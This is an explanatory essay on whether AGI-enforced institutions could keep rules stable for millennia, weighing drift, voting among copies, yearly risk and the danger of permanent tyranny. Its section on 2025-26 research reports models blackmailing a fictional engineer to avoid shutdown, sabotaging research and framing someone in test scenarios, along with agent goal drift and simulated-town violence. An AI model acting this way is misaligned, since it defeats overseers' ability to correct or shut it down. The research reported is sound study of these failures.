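| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
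| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | About 1 in 700,000 | 1.0% |

If copies make errors independently, a single copy is wrong more than 300 times as often as the majority of 11. But adding copies doesn't remove an error they all share, which keeps the majority wrong at least 1% of the time.

If an institution's survival depended on one such decision each decade, it would face 1,000 of them in 10,000 years. Its chance of getting them all right would be about 74% with 11 independent copies, and about 1 in 31,000 with the shared error. But most mistakes wouldn't be fatal, and an institution that noticed one could correct its procedures.

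Copies of one system are likely to make the same errors because they have the same training and blind spots. Briefing them differently helps only with errors that depend on the briefing. The institution could also consult AI systems designed by separate teams, but all of them would need the same goal, so a mistake in the goal would still affect every vote.

#### Applying old rules to a new world

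Interpretation is probably the hardest part of preventing drift. A constitution might ban weapons capable of killing most of humanity, and three thousand years later someone might discover a technology that could cure many diseases but could also serve as such a weapon. An original copy of the AI judge would have to learn a great deal of new science before it could rule on the case, and learning it would make the copy slightly different from the original.

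Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a judge's values have drifted, rather than that it has just learned something. Its conclusion might plainly contradict the original goal. A less informed copy of the judge, after hearing a fair summary, might be confident that the judge had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Or the conclusion might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

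But the paper acknowledges that leaving out one crucial fact can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The institution would therefore need either a strict definition of a fair summary or a rule to trust the better-informed judge unless the case against that judge was overwhelming. These checks also can't catch a flaw in reasoning that all the copies share, because a bad argument that exploited the flaw would convince them all.

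If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and avoid the troublesome argument from then on. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions came up. Stagnation would help a ban on dangerous weapons because nobody would invent new ones, but it would also prevent new defences, and people could lose the chance to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. It may also be hard to screen out dangerous ideas without understanding them.

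The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a book that AGI could preserve values indefinitely because it is potentially immortal. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots".

This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone. It is weaker against the checks Finnveden and colleagues propose, because a city can't restart its founders and ask them whether it has gone wrong. Software mostly stops working because the machines and programs around it change, so an institution would have to preserve or carefully update those too. That is another reason stability would be easiest in a stagnant world.

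Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about alignment and drift than about storage. They know of no specific credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to.

### Disasters and rivals

The institution would also have to survive threats from outside. Ord estimates natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a million years, so an AGI-based institution would have to be much tougher than humanity to last that long.

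Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run by AI would be resilient to natural disasters. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail, whereas AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological pandemics wouldn't affect them. This resilience would help the institution survive, but if the machines outlived humanity, the institution would have failed to prevent human extinction.

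Human opponents could do little harm by refusing to work, because AI systems would do every essential job. To do more, opponents would have to attack, and the institution could watch for that. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's economic output. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade in the past. If its price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6% of today's output.

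Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for space without permission. AI systems that didn't share the institution's goal could be harder to control than people, because a guard may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more advanced than its own. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack could do far more damage in a world with one central power than in a world with many.

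This part of the argument, which they also call solid, assumes that the institution already dominates the world. Hanson thinks such dominance is unlikely. The only route to dominance he finds in MacAskill's book is a sudden leap in ability by a single AI system, and he has long been sceptical of such leaps. Finnveden and colleagues start from an agreement among most of the world's powers. This doesn't require a leap, but it would be an extraordinary political achievement, given that even the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

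A dominant institution could meet a more powerful alien civilisation. Hanson expects this in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think the question is whether an institution could last forever. The sun will also make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. Neither limit matters much for a plan to keep existential risk low for 10,000 years, or even a million.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Setting aside the danger of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They consider 20% a fairly robust minimum for the probability that this is feasible.

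### Constitutions and treaties that enforce themselves

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could use AGI to make a constitution permanent:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
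3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. Restart the original regularly to check that the systems doing the enforcement still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. No existing constitution works like this. Bukele's allies were able to end El Salvador's ban on consecutive presidential terms by replacing the judges, but anyone who wanted to replace the judges in MacAskill's scheme would first have to overpower the robots.

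MacAskill argues that such a constitution could last without the agreement of most of the world. A single country could set one up at home, and it would last if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also make a binding treaty if each could verify that all the military and police AI in both countries had the goal of upholding it. Verifying this would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

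In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further and suggest that such agreements could persist even if both parties came to regret them. Neither side could withdraw from such a treaty the way the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, but many governments would probably refuse to sign one without an exit clause.

If there were several AGI-based institutions, competition between them might also change their values. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asks whether natural selection would then take over. MacAskill's essay suggests that it might not if defence became much easier than attack, because no institution could then conquer another. He admits that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. He thinks the advantage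 could be permanent between star systems, but that would not help a treaty on Earth to last.

#### Work from 2026

More recent work has focused on how governments could make credible promises while AI is still developing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may see those consequences as minor once it has become overwhelmingly powerful. Its aims can also change, because new people take office or power changes the people already there.

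Patell and Guest propose, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They compare this to the idea of treaty-following AI. Such a specification could usefully signal good intentions even if Americans could get around it. They think it would be far harder, and perhaps undesirable, to guarantee that every American AI system would always respect sovereignty. Even AI systems that couldn't attack anyone might do research that led to new weapons.

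They also discuss more speculative devices, such as having a third party hold valuable assets that the United States would lose if it attacked, or building weapons that physically can't carry out a first strike. None of these has to last for millennia. Rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up, so a promise that held for a few decades could be enough to prevent a war.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) considers agreements about how to share wealth and influence after AGI arrives. An online summary from March 2026 compares them to insurance, which people have to buy before they know whether lightning will strike their house. Similarly, a country could gain from agreeing to share the results of the race to AGI, but only while it doesn't know whether it will win. The winner would later have a strong reason to break the agreement. Courts often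 won't enforce such contracts, so some of the deals would depend on AI systems to judge disputes and enforce the terms.

Both pieces concern the period before any AI system is trustworthy enough to enforce a treaty by itself. The million-year argument mostly leaves out this period, but an institution has to survive it before any of the later safeguards can help.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

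Even if all the safeguards work well, the institution may still have some small, constant chance k of ending each year. Its expected lifespan is then about 1/k years. If k is one in a million, that is about a million years, however good the institution's storage is.

| Yearly chance of ending | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
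| 1 in 200 (premodern states) | 200 years | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 95,000 | 95,000 years | 90% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 99.9% | 90% |

The claim that an institution could last "for millions of years" is far stronger than the claim that it could last for 10,000. An institution could fall short of a million years by a factor of 100 and still last long enough to keep existential risk low for ten millennia.

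Nobody has a good estimate of k for an AGI-based institution, and it would be very hard to get one by observation. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a hazard is below 1 in 95,000 a year, we would have to observe about 285,000 years of operation without a failure. Simulations could supply many of those years quickly, but only for situations their designers thought of.

Better engineering wouldn't remove all of the risk, because an AI system that enforces a ban only as a means to some other goal might choose to drop the ban once it finds a better means. That could be harmless if the danger had passed, but disastrous if the system was mistaken.

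#### Lock-in escape velocity

If an institution's chance of ending keeps falling instead of staying constant, its expected duration could be far longer. MacAskill gives the example of a world government whose leaders can initially secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The founders therefore wouldn't need all the technology for permanent stability at the start. Finnveden and colleagues add that the founders wouldn't have to decide at the outset exactly what to make permanent.

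Suppose each stage has a 95% chance of success. Passing 10,000 years takes ten stages, so the chance of lasting that long is about 60%. Passing a million years takes only seven more, and the chance is still 42%. If the chance of failure also halves at each stage, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of ever failing is only about 10%.

The early stages don't require anything unusual. A 5% risk over the first ten years is about 0.5% a year, the same as for premodern states. But the tenth stage lasts 5,120 years, and a 5% risk over that time is about 1 in 100,000 a year. The argument works only if each stage makes the next one safer, which doesn't seem to have happened in premodern states.

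MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that even the American founders might turn out to have done so, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas that go back to its constitution. He isn't confident that this or any other lock-in will happen, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

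He cites purges by Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot as evidence that people in power will try to stay there. Hitler's regime ended 11 years after his 1934 purge, and Pol Pot's fell the year after he told his party to purify itself. Foreign armies overthrew both regimes, a threat that a world government would not face.

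## How present AI systems and AI rules compare with what the argument needs

An AGI-based institution would need AI systems that adopt its founders' goal, apply it to cases nobody foresaw, and keep to it for centuries. Nobody can test this directly, but in 2025 and 2026 several teams tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on small versions of these tasks. The longest experiment ran for 15 days.

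### Teaching a model reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent such behaviour in general, not just in the cases used for training. They measured how often a model gave in to temptation in three invented scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

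| Extra training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About as many similar examples, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most relevant to a long-lived institution. In the training examples, which were ordinary conversations, a person faced the dilemma, but the training also improved the model's behavior when it faced a dilemma itself and could act on its own, as well as its results on a broader set of safety tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

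A 1% failure rate is still far too high for an AI system that guards a permanent rule. If the system faced one serious temptation each decade for 10,000 years, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 9,500 to have a 90% chance of resisting them all. That is roughly a hundredth of the rate in the experiment.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the good behaviour was narrower than it looked. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors did.

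Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training data carries over well even though much of it doesn't. But Anthropic can't yet reliably predict which data will carry over, and the founders of a permanent institution would need to know that before they handed over power.

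### Whether the lesson survives more training

An institution's AI systems would have to keep learning, which could erase what they learned first. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse on similar tests, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI.

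The teams used different models and documents, so we can't tell exactly why their results differ. One likely reason is that the later training in the Anthropic experiment also rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the original lesson. If an institution had to learn new science for centuries, much of its training would not reinforce its goal.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different written descriptions of good behaviour, then trained both on identical examples. The models could end up with different values. This is promising for anyone who wants a constitution to guide an AI system in unforeseen cases, because the text affected how the models generalised from the same examples. It also means that people can't work out a system's values just from the examples it was trained on.

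### Holding a goal under pressure

AI agents can also drift from their instructions during a single long task, without any new training. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel, and all of them drifted at least a little.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Each model managed a fictional investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, drifted from this goal, but the newer models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 rounds.

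The team then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what their predecessor had bought.

This is a problem for the idea of restarting an original copy of an AI judge to check its successors. The copy would have missed centuries of events, so someone would have to brief it, and the briefing would include decisions made by systems that might have drifted. The copy could then adopt the error it was meant to catch. GPT-5.1's results suggest that developers may be able to solve this problem, at least for short handovers between simple tasks.

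Checking for drift by comparing an AI system only with its own early behaviour can also miss errors that were there from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies whose members had value profiles based on an international survey. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 6.4% of the simulated people moved away from the values they had expressed in their first two conversations. Yet the societies ended up with a different mix of values from the one the researchers intended, and some rare combinations became more common.

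### Votes among copies

Since votes among copies remove random errors but not shared ones, it matters how large each kind is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a difficult science test reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change bias.

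The team also found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Voting can reduce this kind of error, but these tests had known right answers, and people may not agree on the right way to apply an old rule to a new technology. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, because many actions can't be undone and retried.

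### One constitution, five societies

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of five small simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents and the same written constitution, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could propose new rules and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

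| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but nobody voted |
| Mixed | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

The constitution didn't determine how the towns turned out. The towns had the same rules and starting conditions, so the differences came mainly from the models. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern. With human constitutions, it is hard to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the country.

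The Claude town was the most successful, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Assuming a constant crime rate, its 15 days without a crime rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one crime every five days. Its agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, and the paper treats anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The proposals may have been sensible, but copies that nearly always agree would be a poor check on one another if they shared a mistake.

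Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. A system that passed every test alone could therefore behave differently among systems from other companies or countries.

### How long today's AI rules are meant to last

None of the main AI rules in force or under discussion is designed to bind people for centuries. Most have no end date, but all are fairly easy to change or end lawfully.

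| Rule | Built-in lifespan | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | None, but with regular reviews | A new EU law |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | None | Any party can leave with about three months' notice |
| Claude's constitution (January 2026) | None; Anthropic expects to revise it | Anthropic can rewrite it |
| US executive order (June 2026) | None | Any president can revoke it |
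| Amodei's proposals (November 2026) | Not yet law | Congress could repeal a law based on them |

The EU AI Act is probably the hardest to repeal. Repealing it would take a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. A country can't withdraw from the act without leaving the EU. Changing what the act requires is easier than repealing it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had not yet taken effect, by up to 16 months.

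The US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to a Lawfare analysis from October 2026. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval. President Biden issued a major order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

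**Claude's constitution** is a different kind of rule because Anthropic uses it to train the AI system it governs. It replaced a list of principles that Anthropic published in 2023. The text is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both main stages of Claude's later training, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

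Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles the first step in MacAskill's scheme for a permanent constitution, which is to train an AI to understand a text and act on it. But MacAskill's AI would enforce the text against anyone who wanted to change it. Anthropic asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present period, partly because training may have given Claude flawed values. Even if the training worked perfectly, Claude would let Anthropic revise the constitution, so the result would not be an AGI-based institution.

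**Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), and calls his proposals an early outline. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and the overall pace of progress. One idea is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he means a limited period.

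In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. State laws could then be a backup if Congress repealed the federal law, although Congress could also override them.

Some proposals for international limits specify how long the limits should last. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes national laws and international bodies to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI for 20 years. If such an arrangement had the same yearly chance of ending as the arms treaties between rival powers, about 4%, it would have a 45% chance of lasting the 20 years.

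### Two ways to read the gap

One possible conclusion from these results is that present models' failures are weak evidence about what will be feasible later. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a stable institution is possible with mature technology and enough investment. A 2025 model copying its predecessor's mistakes doesn't refute that, just as an early aircraft crash didn't show that safe airliners were impossible.

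Progress has also been fast. The newer models in the investment test resisted pressure that had swayed GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.1 was released less than a year and a half after that model. AI may also help fix such failures faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

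However, those problems already had good tests, and nobody has a test for drift over centuries. Today's success may not last either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

The other conclusion is that people will have to choose the institutions before AI systems are reliable enough to be safely put in charge. They will have to decide who may train powerful systems, which goals to give them and who checks the results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. That would also give the institutions more time, but the slowdown would depend on ordinary laws and agreements, which governments can repeal or leave.

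Ordinary rules may be durable enough for this, since they would have to last for years or decades rather than millennia. Even if a rule were as likely to end as a national constitution, about 4.6% a year, it would have a 63% chance of lasting ten years. The rules would also have to be strict enough, and here Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

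## The danger of making the wrong order permanent

An institution that could keep weapons out of use for millennia could probably keep itself in power for that long too, whether or not people still wanted it. So even if AI makes such an institution feasible, it may not be safe to build. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, made the best-known argument for something like it, and Bryan Caplan gave one of the strongest warnings against it.

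### If one invention could ruin civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. A few people would have used the bomb whatever the punishment.

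The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems of coordination when vital interests are at stake.
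- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

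A bomb made from household materials would call for preventive policing, with enough surveillance to catch people while they were preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones monitored by AI. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A weapon that gave an advantage to whichever country struck first would instead call for global governance strong enough to overrule any state. Either system might have to exist before the dangerous invention appeared, because the warning could be as short as a few hours.

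Very strong global governance would be what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that the singleton might then be permanently stable.

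Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the harms, and he warns that even an unused surveillance system risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. He also argues that building the system in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by forestalling a hastier project during a crisis. That would help only if the careful builders, or people like them, were still in charge when the crisis came.

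### Totalitarianism without neighbours

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can keep its elites from comparing it with freer countries only by isolating itself, which makes it fall behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents control its use and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

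Caplan admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, and they don't fit his text very well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of such a state can be at most 20%. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Unless he means a much looser union, that implies a chance above 50%, which would put the overall risk above 12%.

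Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could be used to justify world government. He accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people usually underrate moderation and inaction. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than today's system of states does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become once no free country remained outside it.

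80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a stable totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. It considers this hard to achieve, but advanced AI could make it easier, as earlier sections explained.

### One existential risk for another

A permanent tyranny can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because the term also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia: those that a small group enforces on everyone else, those that nobody wants but nobody can escape, and those that people mistakenly want.

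The last kind may be the hardest to prevent. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a future dictator might not need surveillance, because the regime could design its subjects to support it. People with good intentions could do something similar by giving new beings the moral views of the day. If the Athenians of the fourth century BC had made their order permanent, they would have preserved both slavery and democracy for male citizens.

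To compare the two risks, suppose an institution would cut other existential risks to 0.01% per century (about one in a million per year) for 10,000 years. It also has a probability p of being a permanent tyranny from the start, which we count as exactly as bad as extinction. The chance of a good outcome with the institution is then

(1 − p) × 0.9999^100,

or about 0.99 × (1 − p). The table shows how large p could be before humanity would do better without the institution.

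| Existential risk without the institution | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 years without it | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per century throughout | 1 in 38,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% per century throughout | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1% per century throughout | 90% | 9% |
| 10% per century for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80% | 19% |

People who believe the first row would accept almost any government, which is why Caplan worries about predictions of doom. His own estimate of a 25% chance of tyranny under a single world state would be acceptable in the first two rows and too high in the last two. However, that estimate includes tyrannies that last a thousand years as well as permanent ones. If a permanent tyranny is as much worse than extinction as a good future is better than it, the acceptable chances of tyranny fall by about half.

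In the last row, which represents a time of perils that ends by itself, nearly all of the benefit comes in the first two centuries. An institution that reliably dissolved itself after 200 years would therefore do almost as well, without the danger of permanent tyranny. The case for a permanent institution is much stronger if existential risk would otherwise stay high indefinitely.

The table also leaves out good governments that later turn bad. If a world government had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. Countries today move both into and out of tyranny. If technology made tyranny permanent but left good government fragile, the world would eventually end up with tyranny.

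### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the living

The question of whether one generation may bind the next is much older. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it without owning it or using it up. He calculated from a table of French deaths that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. The people who had agreed to a law would then no longer be a majority. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

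Jefferson didn't think each generation's power to repeal laws was equivalent to having laws expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from getting its way. A law without an end date survives as long as its defenders can block repeal, even if it no longer has enough support to be passed again.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that such frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk an interregnum if nobody renewed the constitution in time. He also thought generations could have obligations to each other. A debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to help repay it. He took people's failure to object to old laws as consent. But he liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

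Protection against extinction looks like a strong case for Madison's side, since later generations have the most to gain from it. But he said the burden must not exceed the benefit, and founders can't know whether it will in 3,000 years. His argument from tacit consent would also fail if people couldn't object, or if someone had designed them never to want to object.

### Ulysses and the dead hand

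Modern defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to his mast. He wanted to hear the sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death, so he told his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* similarly quotes the judge David Brewer, who said that a constitution protects "Peter sober from Peter drunk". The essay responds to the "dead hand" objection that people who died long ago shouldn't constrain the living.

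Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, discusses two objections from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to comparing a constitution with Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The first is that Ulysses knew his later self would be irrational, while later citizens may disagree with the founders in good faith. The second is that Ulysses' crew had exact instructions, while judges have to interpret abstract principles. Kis accepts both differences but argues that even perfectly rational people need to commit themselves to a decision-making procedure, because they will always disagree and some procedures are more likely than others to give the right answer.

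The comparison with Ulysses gets weaker over longer periods. He was right to trust his earlier judgement over his later one, but people in 3,000 years will probably know much more than we do. His ropes were also temporary, since the crew were to untie him once the ship had passed the island.

### Fixing only a few prohibitions

A more modest plan would make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on engineered pandemic pathogens, and leave everything else open to change. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to solve coordination problems that could devastate civilisation.

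An institution that can inspect every laboratory in the world could use the same power for other purposes. A large majority can also be wrong about what to ban. In the United States, 46 of the 48 states ratified the constitutional amendment that prohibited alcohol from 1920, and the country repealed it in 1933. If a ban on a technology were permanent, people might discover too late that they needed the technology for defence.

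### Fixing the procedure and leaving the results open

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which Kis defends, the political theorist Stephen Holmes argues that future generations need a settled procedure to decide anything together. On this approach, founders would make the rules for changing laws permanent but not the laws themselves.

Procedures also favour some people over others. Under the US constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. A permanent world constitution would have to define who can vote, and if digital minds could vote, whoever could make the most copies of them might win every election. People can also use an open procedure to abolish it, as the French parliament did when it handed power to Pétain in 1940.

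### Expiry dates

Jefferson's solution was to make rules lapse unless people renewed them. One clause of the US constitution is a good argument for this. Until 1808, it protected the import of enslaved people from any federal ban or constitutional amendment. Jefferson, by then president, signed a ban that took effect on the first day the constitution allowed. Without the expiry date, ending the trade would have been much harder.

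A government that controls renewal can defeat the purpose of an expiry date. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. A Nazi parliament renewed it twice, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. AI enforcement might prevent this, and MacAskill mentions temporary AI-enforced treaties.

Expiry can also end protection that people still need. A ban with a 19-year term would need about 526 renewals in 10,000 years. For a 90% chance that all of them succeeded, each renewal could have no more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. Founders could make the ban permanent and set only its enforcement powers to expire, but if those powers lapsed, the ban would be no stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention.

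### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection.

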